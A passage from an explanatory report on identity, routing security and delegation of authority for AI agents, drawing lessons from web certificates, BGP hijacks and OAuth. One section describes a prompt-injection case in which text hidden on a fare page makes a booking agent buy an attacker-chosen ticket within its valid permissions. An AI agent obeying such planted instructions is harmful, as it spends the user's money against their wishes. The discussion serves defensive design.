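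Nobody had broken a rule. Carroll owned a real company and controlled the domain, and company names are not globally unique, as Helme points out in *The power to revoke lies with the CA*. Comodo revoked the certificate anyway, in March 2018 according to Sectigo's *On Comodo CA's Recent Revocation of an SSL Certificate for Kentucky-based Stripe*. Helme argues that it did so because Carroll had embarrassed CAs over their main source of revenue. The next month Hardeman (2018) complained on a Mozilla mailing list that another CA had issued a certificate to the same company, and was told that the certificate complied fully with the EV rules.

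As a partial remedy, DigiCert (2018) compared each application with the EV certificates it had already issued, and if the name was taken, it asked the existing holder to confirm the request. But DigiCert could check only its own records, and it admitted that the process for resolving conflicts was not well defined.

Even accurate company names seem to have had little effect on users' behavior. In *The Web's Identity Crisis* (2019), Thompson, Shelton and colleagues tested this on Chrome users for two weeks in January 2019. They hid the company name from a random 1% of users and compared them with another 1% who still saw it, with millions of installations in each group. If people relied on the name, those who no longer saw it should have left pages sooner, submitted fewer forms, downloaded fewer files or used saved credit card details less often.

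Most of these measures did not change, but people who saw the name were more likely to click on it and open the panel with details about the site. Visits to one of the 20 most visited EV sites fell slightly when the name was missing. The researchers also surveyed more than 1,800 people in the United States and Britain about EV displays, including a version of Carroll's attack, and more than 1,000 about different ways of showing the web address. None of the 14 rounds of designs significantly improved people's understanding of who ran a login page.

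The researchers all worked for Google, which had to decide whether Chrome should keep showing the company name, but the size of the experiment makes it hard to dismiss. Its main limitation is that the sites were genuine, so it could not detect whether someone who already suspects a strange web address would look for a company name. Chrome and Firefox moved the name out of the address bar later in 2019.

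### Why phishing sites have valid certificates

A *phishing* site imitates a real one to steal passwords or card numbers. A fraudster who registers stripe-billing.example controls that domain, so a CA can correctly issue a DV certificate for it. The checks are automatic and certificates are cheap or free, so he can get one within minutes. The browser then encrypts the customer's password and sends it to the fraudster. The certificate accurately shows that whoever runs the site controls the domain, but the customer wants to know which company runs it.

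Encryption spread because the browser does all the checking. It compares the domain the user asked for with the name in the certificate and blocks the connection if they differ. Browsers couldn't check company names this way because they had no way to determine which company the user had in mind. They could only display a name and rely on the user to notice it, or to notice that it was missing. Thompson and colleagues therefore recommend full-page warnings over reassuring labels.

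Domain names also confuse people. In *Measuring Identity Confusion with Uniform Resource Locators*, Reynolds, Kumar and colleagues (2020) describe the full domain name as the only part of a web address whose identity information nobody can falsify. But they found that even users who were confident in reading addresses fell for ones disguised in various ways.

Software may do better than people here. An agent can compare two domain names character by character every time, and it will not overlook a missing label if its programmers made the check compulsory. People's failure to notice EV is therefore weak evidence about whether agents could use company credentials. Carroll's experiment is more relevant, because an agent told to pay "Stripe, Inc" would face the same two companies unless it already had a domain or a company registration number to compare.

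### Names and registries for agents

Several proposals would give agents names based on domains. *Efficient and Secure Discovery for AI Agents* (Seethiraju, Thakar and colleagues, 2026) describes two. With the Agent Name Service, software that wants to reach an agent looks up the domain in the agent's name, then several further DNS records, including a fingerprint of the certificate the agent should present. It also has to query a separate agent registry. With DNS-AID, the software looks up a record that gives the agent's location, then the certificate fingerprint, then any details stored elsewhere that the first record points to.

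DNS-AID requires signed DNS records, which changes who can vouch for a name. The operator of the DNS root signs for the operator of .com, which signs for each domain under .com that uses signatures. An intruder at a Dutch CA could not produce a valid record for google.com in this system. But if the operator of .com misbehaved, nobody could drop it, as browsers dropped DigiNotar, without losing every .com name. Seethiraju and colleagues at Verisign, which runs .com, argue that a single DNS response could hold everything needed to find an agent. They estimate its size at 1,026 bytes, below a practical limit of 1,232, but they based this on data from other online services because data on live agents is scarce.

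Raskar, Chari and colleagues (2025), in *Upgrade or Switch*, think the existing system may not be enough for the trillions of agents they expect, which would move and change within seconds. They consider a new index that updates in less than a second. Their strongest point is that cancelling a certificate is still slow, although issuing one now takes seconds. Their argument from the number of agents is weaker, because one certificate can cover an operator with millions of agents. Someone would also have to decide who may write to a new index and remove those who abuse it.

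*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) proposes a design for agents that work across companies. Each organisation runs its own CA, which may vouch only for that organisation's agents. The paper tested this rule by asking one organisation's CA to issue certificates in another's name. Without the rule, the AI models refused 75% of these requests, and with it the system stopped all of them. The rule deals with the flaw that made DigiNotar so dangerous. However, the test was a simulation in which the participants had already accepted one another, so it doesn't show how Ana's shop should treat an organisation it has never heard of, which could be a fraudster whose CA correctly vouches for the fraudster's own agents.

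*Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), a draft by staff at Cloudflare and Amazon, proposes a format for agent registries. An operator publishes a "card" with details such as a contact address, its agent's purpose and how many requests to expect, and a registry is a list of links to such cards. Anyone can publish a registry, and a website can choose which to use. Because operators write their own cards, a registry that lists cards without checking them adds nothing to their reliability. The draft also allows registries that only authorised clients can read. An operator might not be able to find out if someone listed a false card in its name there.

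| System | Who can vouch | Who can remove a bad voucher | Can outsiders see what it has approved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web certificates | Any CA in the root store | Each browser maker | Yes, where browsers require logging |
| DNS-AID | The domain's owner and the DNS operators above it | Nobody, in practice, for an operator like .com's | Only by looking up each name |
| Agent Trust Infrastructure | Each organisation, for its own agents | Each partner organisation | Its log is of agents' actions |
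| Web Bot Auth registries | Whoever keeps the list | Each website, by choosing another list | Only if the keeper allows it |
| Cloudflare's Verified bots | Cloudflare | Each website, by changing its settings or provider | Yes, in a public directory |

### Gatekeepers with other interests

Lists of approved bots resemble root stores because a large company decides whom millions of others will trust by default. Both can create conflicts of interest. Google runs a CA as well as making Chrome, so it was judging a competitor when it removed Entrust. But it had to justify the decision publicly, based on written rules and incident reports that anyone could read, and Mozilla independently reached the same conclusion.

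Removal affects agents very differently. When Chrome dropped Entrust, websites kept their names and visitors and only had to buy certificates from another supplier. An agent that Cloudflare drops from its list has no other supplier, because Cloudflare itself checks agents for the sites it protects. The agent's operator could lose customers within hours, possibly to a product that Cloudflare sells. A gatekeeper that also charged agents for access would have a reason to obstruct those that didn't pay.

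These are risks rather than findings of abuse, and Cloudflare has a reason to be fair because its customers want useful agents to reach them. But Comodo's treatment of Carroll shows that a company may withdraw an accurate credential when it becomes inconvenient. The safeguards that worked for certificates would be easy to copy: written criteria for admission, published reasons for every removal, and a public history of changes to the list. Agents need one more safeguard, a practical way for websites to accept an agent that another registry has approved. The format from Cloudflare and Amazon would make that technically simple, but most sites will probably keep whatever list their provider turns on.

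## Getting others to check: routing security

A signature on an agent's request helps a website only if the website checks it. Sites have little reason to install checking software until many agents sign, and agent operators have little reason to sign until many sites check. Routing, which is how networks work out where to send traffic, has the same problem because address holders sign records that other networks must check. Researchers have measured signing and checking separately, so routing is a good guide to how much protection voluntary adoption brings.

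### How a false route spreads

The internet joins about 88,000 separately run networks, each with its own number. A network's routers use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell neighbouring networks which blocks of addresses it can deliver traffic to. For example, if network 10 holds a block, it announces the block to network 20. Network 20 adds its own number and announces the path "20, 10" to network 30, which announces "30, 20, 10". The last number on the path is the *origin*, the network where the addresses should be.

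A router that receives several routes to the same block generally prefers a route through a paying customer, then the route with the shortest path. If one announced block lies inside another, the router uses the route to the smaller block for addresses in both, whatever its path. BGP itself does not check that network 10 holds the addresses or that the path exists.

On 24 February 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube on the orders of Pakistan's government. It announced a route to a block of 256 addresses that included all three addresses of youtube.com. YouTube was announcing a route to a larger block of 1,024 addresses that contained those 256. Routers prefer the route to the smaller block, so those that received both used Pakistan Telecom's. That route should have stayed inside Pakistan, but it leaked to PCCW Global, which connected Pakistan Telecom to the wider internet, and PCCW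 passed it on. The timeline below draws on RIPE NCC's *YouTube Hijacking*, a study by Europe's address registry, and CircleID's *Pakistan Hijacks YouTube*, an analysis by the monitoring company Renesys.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:47 | Pakistan Telecom announces the 256 addresses and PCCW passes the route on |
| 18:49:30 | 97 of the networks that Renesys monitors carry the false route |
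| 20:07 | YouTube announces the same 256 addresses and wins back some of its traffic |
| 20:18 | YouTube announces them again as two blocks of 128 |
| 21:01 | PCCW withdraws the false route |

Renesys estimated that the false route reached just over two-thirds of the internet. YouTube tried to override it by announcing even smaller blocks, but this helped only in some places, because those announcements reached 21 of the networks that report to RIPE NCC, compared with 105 for the block of 256 addresses.

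Pakistan Telecom had fewer than 1,000 address blocks to announce, so PCCW could have prevented this by keeping a list of them and refusing any other route from Pakistan Telecom. Networks further away had no such list and accepted the route because it came from PCCW, a neighbour they normally relied on. PCCW had in turn relied on Pakistan Telecom to announce only valid routes.

### Signing the origin

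The main remedy is the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), which gives distant networks something to check. It works like this:

1. The holder of an address block signs a *route origin authorisation* (ROA). This names the block, the network that may originate it, and the smallest piece of it that the network may announce separately.
2. The holder's key has a certificate that leads back to one of the five regional registries that hand out addresses. The registries know who holds what, unlike a phone company that vouches for a number somebody else assigned.
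3. Other networks run software that downloads the records, checks the signatures and passes the results to their routers.
4. The routers compare each announcement with the records. It is *valid* if it matches one, *invalid* if a record covers the block but the origin or the size is wrong, and *unknown* if no record covers it.
5. A network that practises *route origin validation* drops invalid announcements and accepts unknown ones.

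If YouTube had signed a record for its 1,024 addresses that didn't allow announcements of smaller blocks, Pakistan Telecom's announcement would have been invalid both because it had the wrong origin and because its block was too small. But YouTube's emergency announcements would also have been invalid, because they were for smaller blocks too. A holder can avoid this by allowing smaller blocks in advance, although an attacker who fakes the holder's origin can then announce those blocks and pass the check.

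Twitter's experience suggests that the remedy works. *When Local Blocks Go Global* (Madory, 2026) recounts how a provider trying to block Twitter during the February 2021 coup in Myanmar leaked false routes and disrupted the service across the region. Twitter then signed records for all its routes. When a Russian provider made the same mistake a year later, the damage outside Russia was much smaller.

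### Many sign and few check

Signing has spread quickly. Signed records covered a majority of IPv4 routes for the first time on 1 May 2024, according to *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (Madory, 2024). The network operator Hurricane Electric found records for 67.4% of all routes on 29 June 2026, as cited in Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026). The share slipped to 67.2% over the next four weeks because the total number of routes grew faster than the number signed.

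Signing can spread quickly when a few organisations hold most of the addresses, as in China. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* reports that the signed share of Chinese routes rose from 4% to 81% between April and July 2026, after the national registry published records for the large providers. A single record grew from 69 entries to 19,975.

Checking is harder to measure because it happens inside other companies' routers. Li, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *RoVista*, found a way to detect it from outside. They looked for servers that were reachable only through an invalid route, and for ordinary computers that number every packet they send from one running counter. A test then goes as follows:

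1. The researchers contact the computer repeatedly to see how fast its counter is rising.
2. They send the server ten requests that carry the computer's address as a forged source.
3. The server sends ten replies to the computer, which never asked for them. The computer answers with ten refusals, so its counter jumps by ten.
4. If the computer's network drops invalid routes, the refusals never reach the server. The server assumes its replies got lost and sends them again, and the counter jumps a second time.

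One jump therefore means that nothing blocked the invalid route, and two jumps mean that the computer's network, or a network that serves it, blocked it. The method works only because networks still let out packets with forged source addresses. A network's score is the share of such servers that its computers cannot reach. In September 2023, 12.3% of the 28,314 networks tested had a full score, up from 6.3% of networks in December 2021. Another 36.2% scored zero, and the rest blocked some invalid routes but not others.

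Chung's *RoVista+* describes a newer project that can also tell whether a network does its own checking. The team announces its own addresses, serves a contradictory signed record to one piece of checking software at a time, and watches which networks lose contact. In measurements that began in May 2025, 2,942 of 21,827 networks (13.5%) were protected, and only 1,127 of those did their own checking. Changes to the records took one to two hours to have an effect. YouTube's outage lasted a little over two hours, so signing a record after an attack starts would help very little.

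Risk partly explains the gap between signing and checking. *Routing security in APAC* (2026), from the Asia-Pacific registry APNIC, says that signing is low-risk and well supported by tools, while operators put off checking for fear of dropping legitimate traffic. In February, 2.0% of IPv4 routes were invalid, many probably because of clerical mistakes, and a network that drops those routes may cut its customers off from real destinations. Li and colleagues found that some networks check their neighbours' routes but exempt those from paying customers. They also heard from BIT, an internet provider that turned checking on in 2018 and abandoned it the same year after a bug crashed its routers.

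### Forging the rest of the path

Origin validation examines only the last number on the path, and an attacker can write any number there. On 17 August 2022, somebody used network 209243 to announce 256 Amazon addresses that Celer Bridge, a cryptocurrency service, depended on. The path ended in 14618, one of Amazon's own network numbers. Amazon's signed record allowed that origin and blocks as small as 256 addresses, so the announcement was valid. Traffic followed it because it covered a much smaller block than the one Amazon was announcing, which had about two million addresses. The attacker stole roughly $235,000 in two and a half hours, according to Ipregistry.

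In the terms used for agents, the origin is an identifier without authentication. The signed record authorizes network 14618 to announce the block, but the announcement contains no proof that it came from 14618.

A newer kind of record, *Autonomous System Provider Authorization* (ASPA), closes much of this gap. Each network signs a list of its providers, the companies it pays to connect it to the rest of the internet. If 14618 had published a list that omitted 209243, routers that checked the list could have rejected the forged path in most positions on the internet. Zhang and Herdes point out in *ASPA* that a provider can still deceive its own customers by inventing a direct link to the victim, because the lists don't cover links between networks that exchange traffic as equals.

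APNIC (2026) counted 87 networks with these lists at the end of 2024 and 556 a year later. By 26 July 2026 there were 2,229, or 2.5% of all networks, according to Ipregistry. ARIN's *NRO RPKI Program* (2025) reports that all five registries have committed to supporting the lists by the end of 2026. Routers also have to start checking the lists.

The most complete remedy is BGPsec, which the IETF specified in 2017. Every network on a path signs the announcement before passing it on, so an attacker cannot add a network that never took part. Routers must do new cryptographic work, and after nine years almost no networks use it. Partial adoption also protects few paths, because a path counts as signed only if every network on it takes part. If half of all networks adopted BGPsec at random, only about 6% of paths through four networks would qualify (0.5⁴).

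In *BGP Security in Partial Deployment*, Lychev, Goldberg and Schapira (2013) asked how much security signed paths would add if everyone already validated origins. They simulated attacks on a map of 39,056 networks and varied how much weight each network gave to security when choosing a route. They cite a survey of 100 operators in which 10 said they would rank security first, 20 would rank it below cost, and 41 would rank it below both cost and path length. The other 29 didn't answer.

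Those preferences permit a *downgrade attack*. Suppose a network has a signed route to a bank through five other networks, and an attacker offers an unsigned route through three at the same cost. An operator who ranks path length above security will take the attacker's route, even though the network has BGPsec and already had a safe route. Lychev and colleagues found that signed paths brought only "meagre" benefits under the most popular ranking. Even with half of all networks taking part, ranking security second worked much less well than ranking it first. Large deployments gave excellent protection when security came first, so the benefits depended on whether operators would give up cheaper or shorter routes for signed ones.

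A website that accepts signed and unsigned agents on equal terms has made the same choice. An impostor can simply leave the signature off.

### The arithmetic of partial adoption

If a share *s* of senders sign, a share *v* of receivers check, and the two are independent, both happen in *s* × *v* of interactions. Signing protects at most that share, because a signature can still fail in other ways, as Amazon's record did.

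For routing, *s* is about 67%, and Chung's figures give a *v* of 13.5%. APNIC uses a different method and finds that 26.6% of its measurement points are behind networks that validate.

The most quoted figures for agents come from DataDome's *The AI Agent Identity Crisis*. DataDome, which sells protection against bots, estimates that 80% of AI agents don't identify themselves properly, meaning by a signature, a published list of IP addresses or a similar check. It also tested 698,214 websites by sending them requests under the name of ChatGPT's browsing agent from IP addresses that didn't belong to OpenAI. Of these websites, 79.7% let the requests through and 17.8% blocked them.

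| | Sign (*s*) | Check (*v*) | Protected at most (*s* × *v*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes, using Chung's figure | 67% | 13.5% | 9% |
| Routes, using APNIC's figure | 67% | 26.6% | 18% |
| Agents, using DataDome's estimates | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Agents, counting only signatures | 3% | 20% | 0.7% |

The last row uses data from Staufer and colleagues, who found that one of 30 prominent agents signed its requests at the end of 2025. They also found that seven of the 30 (23%) had published addresses, which is close to DataDome's 20%.

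DataDome's 4% figure for websites is the weaker of its two estimates, and is more an illustration than a measurement. Sites that stopped the impostor may block every bot, including the real ChatGPT agent, without verifying anything, and sites that let it in may have been showing a public page to anyone who asked, which is not a mistake. DataDome did not test how many sites check an agent's identity before taking an order, which is what matters for Ana's shop.

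The formula also shows that more checking would help more than more signing. If every remaining route got a signed record, the 9% in the first row would rise only to 13.5%. If 67% of networks checked instead, it would rise to 45%. For a single agent operator, the immediate benefit of signing is *v*, the share of sites that will notice. With *v* at 20% or less, an operator might understandably wait.

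### Large networks that check for others

Agents that sign do not visit sites at random, and some agents and sites account for far more traffic than others. If *s* and *v* are both 20%, the true overlap could be anything from zero to 20%, depending on whether the agents that sign visit the sites that check. Weighting each agent and site by its traffic makes more sense. If half of all agent visits came from agents that sign and 70% went to sites that check, the product would be 35%.

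A large network that drops a false route also keeps it from reaching the smaller networks that connect through it. Li and colleagues gave 16 of the 17 networks at the top of the internet a score of at least 94%, and gave the other, Deutsche Telekom, zero. In Chung's data, each network that checks routes itself protects, on average, between one and two others that don't. When Comcast's checking took effect, 94 networks lost the invalid route at the same time.

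This helps explain the limited spread of a route leak on 16 June 2026, when India ordered a temporary block on the messaging service Telegram over exam fraud. The Indian carrier Rcom announced Telegram's addresses as its own and leaked the routes abroad, much as Pakistan Telecom had done. Telegram's routes had signed records, and the false one reached only 1.6% of Kentik's monitoring points. The contrast with 2008 exaggerates the effect of checking, because the Rcom route that Kentik measured was for a block of the same size as Telegram's, so routers did not automatically prefer it. Even so, Madory thinks the signed records probably kept the number low. He adds that the leak would never have left India if Rcom's one transit provider and two other Indian networks had also checked.

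Partial checking can hide hijacks from some of their victims, although the same hijacks would be possible without it. Suppose network A reaches the internet through network B, which drops a false route, so A never sees it. A's traffic to the real destination passes through B and then C, which does not check and has accepted the false route. C sends the traffic to the attacker, while A's own routing table looks normal. *Understanding the Stealthy BGP Hijacking Risk in the ROV Era* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) modelled this across 77,600 networks and put the attacker's overall chance of success at 14.1%. It also found 318 likely cases in two months of 2025.

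Web intermediaries can do for websites some of what large networks do for routing. Suppose a company that handles traffic for a fifth of all websites, as Cloudflare does, began checking agents' signatures for every customer. If 20% of websites were already checking, both among its customers and elsewhere, that one decision would raise *v* from 20% to 36%. Only its customers would benefit, though, whereas a large network that drops a false route also protects networks that never asked it to.

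Agent schemes also lack anything like the "invalid" result. Once YouTube signs a record for its addresses, an announcement from any other origin contradicts that record, and a router can drop it with some confidence. A Web Bot Auth key directory doesn't commit the operator to signing every request, so an unsigned request in ShopHelper's name may be a forgery or may come from a part of ShopHelper that doesn't sign yet. An operator could fix this by publishing a promise to sign everything. Sites could then reject unsigned requests that used its name, although an agent that gave no name would still be "unknown".

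### What agent protocols could learn

Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026), in *From TCP/IP to MCP*, compare this history with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that agents use to call outside tools such as email or databases. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and by February 2026 there were more than 70,000 MCP servers. Bucknall and colleagues argue that security becomes harder to add as a protocol spreads. Some of the reasons are practical, such as cost and compatibility. Others are economic, such as security measures that bring benefits only after others adopt them too.

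The main example Bucknall and colleagues give is HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic and relies on certificates. The IETF standardised it in 2000, yet in 2017 half of the most popular websites still used the unencrypted version by default. Bucknall and colleagues credit its spread to free and simple certificates, browser warnings about unencrypted sites, and a US rule for federal websites. They describe similarly slow adoption of signed DNS records (still in single-digit percentages), IPv6, and RPKI.

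All four examples are slow cases, so they cannot show how often retrofitting fails. They also differ in how much checking was happening at the start, which matters for agents. Browsers already checked certificates when most websites had none, so *v* in the formula was close to 100%, and a site that bought a certificate got the full benefit without waiting for other sites. When networks began signing routes, almost nobody checked the signatures. Agent signatures are closer to routing than to HTTPS, so free signing tools alone would probably produce many signatures that few sites check.

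Lack of incentive also explains only part of why checking routes lags far behind signing them. A network that drops false routes protects its own customers' traffic even if no other network checks. The more likely obstacle is that false routes are rare, while customers complain the same day if an operator drops a legitimate one. Websites face a similar choice, since a shop that turns away unsigned agents loses orders at once and may never learn which frauds it avoided.

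MCP's short history does support the argument about compatibility. In March 2025 its designers added optional access control for servers, which relied on a registration method that many developers struggled to implement. Bucknall and colleagues cite a study that found a flaw related to this method in 96.6% of the servers it tested. The designers switched to a better method in November 2025 but kept the old one as a fallback, and any such fallback can let an attacker force a downgrade to the older method.

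In April 2026, the company OX Security reported that MCP's official software could run arbitrary commands if an attacker altered its settings. Anthropic replied that the protocol relies on trustworthy settings and that developers must protect them. One proposed fix would have broken startup for every existing server of that type.

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that the internet's difficulties are a lower bound on what agent protocols could face. That goes further than their evidence, and they acknowledge that they have not measured a security deficit in MCP. The Chinese figures are evidence against the conclusion, because they show that a change that depends on a few large organisations can happen in months.

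Agent protocols are in a similar position. The foundation that now oversees MCP has eight top-tier members, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Cloudflare. These companies make many of the most used agents and handle traffic for a large part of the web, so they could raise *s* and *v* together by turning on signing and checking by default. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that concentrated control might help security in this way. But the foundation's charter caps the top tier at eight, and MCP's two lead maintainers hold their posts for life, so website owners have little formal means of pressing for these defaults.

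## Passing authority from one agent to another

Even if every website checked signatures, a valid signature would identify only the software that sent the request. Agents can delegate tasks to other agents, so two or three companies may be between that software and the person whose money it is spending.

Suppose Ana wants to fly to Chicago. She authorizes a software travel agent run by one company to spend up to $500. The travel agent passes the task to a booking agent run by a second company, and the booking agent contacts an airline that has never dealt with the travel agent or Ana.

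| Party | What it must be able to check |
|---|---|
| Travel agent | That the instruction came from Ana, and what limits she set |
| Booking agent | That the travel agent may spend Ana's money on flights, how much, and whether it may pass that authority on |
| Airline | Which software is calling, whether its authority leads back to Ana, whether any agent passed on more than it had received, whether this ticket is within the limits, and whether anyone has cancelled the grant |
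| Ana | Afterwards, which agent made which choice |

In *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, an August draft addressed to the IETF's WIMSE group, Reece (2026) argues that no widely deployed mechanism lets a company check a delegation chain on its own if the chain began at another company. Several older methods partly solve this problem.

### Passwords and OAuth tokens

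Ana could give the travel agent her airline password and card number, and it would pass them to the booking agent. Her $500 limit would then exist only in her instructions to the travel agent, so neither the airline nor the card company could enforce it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) points out that such a limit depends on the agent behaving as expected and resisting attacks.

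With OAuth, Ana can leave her card with a payment service and give the agent limited access to it:

1. The travel agent sends Ana's browser to the payment service with a list of the permissions it wants.
2. Ana logs in there and approves payments for travel up to $500.
3. The payment service sends back a one-time code, which the agent exchanges for an *access token*.
4. The agent presents the token with each payment, and the service checks that it has not expired and covers the payment.

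The agent never receives the password or the card number, and the payment service enforces the limit. Basic OAuth describes permissions with short labels such as "payments", but RFC 9396, a 2023 extension, can include details such as an amount.

When the booking agent needs to pay, the travel agent could hand over its own token, but then the booking agent could spend the full $500 and the payment service could not tell the two agents apart. Ana could instead approve the booking agent separately, but then she would have to be available every time one agent hires another.

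### Proxy certificates

Scientists had a similar problem two decades ago. A physicist might start an overnight job on one laboratory's computers, and the job would have to fetch data from a second laboratory. The second laboratory needed to verify whose job it was, but the physicist would be asleep and could not type a password.

RFC 3820, an IETF standard from 2004, addressed this with *proxy certificates*. The computer running the job generated a new key pair and sent the public key to the physicist's machine, which used the physicist's key to sign a short-lived certificate for the new key. The job could sign a further certificate for another computer in the same way. The second laboratory followed the signatures back to the physicist's ordinary certificate, and no private key had to leave the machine that created it.

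A proxy certificate could also restrict the rights it passed on. The rights at the end of a chain could not exceed what every certificate in it allowed, and a laboratory had to reject any certificate whose restrictions its software could not interpret. But RFC 3820 defined only two policies, one that passed on all of the user's rights and one that passed on none. Anything in between needed a policy language that every laboratory's software supported, so in practice proxies usually passed on all or nearly all of the user's rights. A thief who copied a proxy and its key from a shared disk could act as the physicist until the proxy expired, often 12 hours after it was issued.

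The laboratories had also agreed in advance which certificate authorities to accept. Ana's airline has no such agreement with the company behind her travel agent.

### Token exchange

RFC 8693, published in 2020, adds *token exchange* to OAuth. An agent takes a token it has received to an authorization server and gets a new one for the next step. The new token can record who is acting for whom. After two exchanges, the airline might receive a token with these contents:

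```
{
  "sub": "ana",
  "aud": "airline.example",
  "scope": "book_flight",
  "act": {
    "sub": "booking-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "travel-agent" }
  }
}
```

The first "sub" is the person whose authority the agent is using, and "aud" is the intended recipient. The outer "act" identifies the current agent, and the inner "act" identifies the previous one.

Listing the earlier agents helps anyone who investigates later, but it protects the airline less than it seems to. Under RFC 8693, the airline must ignore earlier actors, such as the travel agent, when deciding whether to grant access. The list also omits what each earlier agent was allowed to do, so the airline cannot see whether the booking agent received more authority than the travel agent had. It has to trust that the server that issued the token checked this. Reece adds that the airline cannot verify that Ana was the principal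 at every step.

This arrangement is reasonable within one company that runs the server itself. When three companies are involved, the airline is in much the same position as a phone company that receives an A-level attestation from a carrier it knows nothing about.

### Macaroons

*Macaroons*, which Arnar Birgisson and colleagues described in 2014, are tokens whose holders can add restrictions but cannot remove them. They use a keyed fingerprint function, H, which takes a secret and a line of text and produces a value that nobody can work backwards from. Suppose the payment service has a secret key, K:

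1. The service computes T₀ = H(K, "Ana's account") and then T₁ = H(T₀, "at most $500"). It gives the travel agent both lines of text and T₁, but not T₀.
2. The travel agent adds the line "flights only, at most $450" and computes T₂ = H(T₁, that line). It gives the booking agent all three lines and T₂.
3. The booking agent presents the lines and T₂ to the payment service, which starts from K, repeats the calculation and compares the results.

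To remove the $450 limit, the booking agent would need T₁, which it cannot calculate from T₂. It could add a line allowing $900, but the service enforces every line, so the limit would still be $450. The travel agent also narrowed the token without contacting anyone.

However, only someone who holds K can check a macaroon, so the airline would have to ask the payment service or hold K itself. If it held K, it could also create tokens for Ana's account. Biscuit, a later design cited in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), uses digital signatures instead, so anyone with the right public key can check a token. A basic macaroon also does not record who added each line, so it would not help Ana find out which agent had chosen a bad ticket.

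### Authority that can only shrink

Macaroons prevent a holder from passing on more authority than it has, and many agent proposals now adopt the same rule. An agent with permitted actions *A* and spending cap *c* may pass on actions *A′* and cap *c′* only if *A′* ⊆ *A* and *c′* ≤ *c*. The number of further handovers allowed must fall each time.

| Handover | Permitted actions | Cap | Further handovers allowed |
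|---|---|---|---|
| Ana to travel agent | Search, book flights, book hotels | $500 | 2 |
| Travel agent to booking agent | Search, book flights | $450 | 1 |
| Booking agent to airline | Book one flight to Chicago | $430 | 0 |

If each party signs the grant it makes, the airline can compare every row with the one above it. If the booking agent had written $600 in the last row, its signature would still be valid, but the airline would see that $600 exceeds the $450 in the row above and refuse.

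*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) formalises the rule for agents' certificates. A sub-agent's access level and request rate may not exceed its parent's, and it may use only models that its parent may use. Each certificate also contains a fingerprint of the agent's tools. If an agent certified to write and test code later installs a web browser, the fingerprint no longer matches, and the agent loses access until a person or organisation approves the change. Verification took 97 microseconds in Zhou's simpler design, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle.

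The rule does not limit total spending. Suppose the travel agent gives the booking agent a cap of $450 and a hotel agent a cap of $300. Each is below $500, but together the two agents can spend $750. Zhou's ordering and the narrowing rule in Reece's requirements compare each grant only with its parent, so both grants would pass. The travel agent could divide the budget into $350 and $150, but then the hotel agent couldn't use any money left over from the flight. The booking agent could also use one grant at two airlines, neither of which would know about the other's sale.

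To prevent this, someone has to keep a running total. Card issuers already do, which is a good reason to leave the card with a service that enforces the limit, as South and colleagues propose. The drawback is that every purchase needs a live check. Reece wants recipients to decide without contacting the organisation where the authority began, because such a call slows each request, fails when that organisation's server is down, and shows the organisation where its agents are active. Avoiding the call makes sense when an agent is only reading a calendar, but live checks are already normal for payments and probably worth these drawbacks.

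### The confused deputy

In 1988, the programmer Norm Hardy described an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, which turned customers' code into runnable programs, had permission to write usage statistics in a system directory. Customers could choose the file where the compiler wrote its debugging output, and one entered the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The customer didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing data.

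Hardy called the compiler a *confused deputy*, a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. He proposed that the customer hand over permission to write the output file along with the file's name. The compiler would then have used the customer's permission to write that file, and the attempt to overwrite the bills would have failed.

A booking agent that is allowed to change thousands of customers' bookings could make the same mistake if a stranger asked it to change Ana's. Reece's draft would require the airline to check both that the agent may change bookings and that the person it is acting for may change Ana's. Giving the agent all of that person's rights is a poor substitute for these checks, because anyone who took control of the agent could do whatever that person could.

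Prompt injection is a new case that Hardy's remedy does not solve. Suppose the booking agent compares fares on a web page where an attacker has hidden an instruction for agents to choose a particular $445 non-refundable ticket, and it buys that ticket. Ana granted the authority, the travel agent narrowed it correctly, and the booking agent used its own key and stayed within its limits. Every credential is valid, but Ana gets a ticket she would not have chosen. The attacker influenced how the agent used a permission Ana had given, and did not use anyone else's.

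Reece therefore treats prompt injection as outside the scope of delegation rules. Zhou cites a dataset in which such attacks succeeded every time against unprotected agents, and proposes signed records that can show afterwards where the malicious text entered. Narrow grants still limit the damage, since a hijacked booking agent cannot book a hotel or spend $5,000. Ana could restrict an attacker further by specifying a refundable economy ticket on the 14th, but specifying everything would mean doing most of the agent's work herself.

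Ana could also approve the purchase just before the agent makes it. Under Reece's requirements, an approval must be tied to the exact action and work only once, so Ana's phone would show the flight, the fare conditions and the price before she signed. A hijacked agent might still show her one ticket and submit another, unless the system ties the purchase to what she was shown. Even then, her signature does not prove that she read the details.

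An attacker might also waste her approvals. If the airline's software marks an approval as used before checking that it matches the order, anyone able to submit a slightly different order can use up the approval without buying anything. Reece's draft allows software to mark an approval as used only when the software accepts the action. The draft includes reports from two projects, EMILIA and OASNT, which indicate that both can tie an approval to an exact action and stop the approval from being used again. Neither can yet pass the condition "a human must approve this" along the whole chain of grants.

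### The Salesloft Drift theft

A theft in August 2025 illustrates how much one compromised link can expose. The software company Salesloft offered Drift, an AI chat agent for business websites. Hundreds of businesses had used OAuth to connect Drift to Salesforce, where they kept customer records, so Drift's systems held tokens for all of them.

Salesloft said its investigation found that intruders had access to its GitHub account between March and June, then reached Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. Google's threat researchers found that from 8 August until at least 18 August, the intruders used the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Google later said more than 700 organisations were potentially affected.

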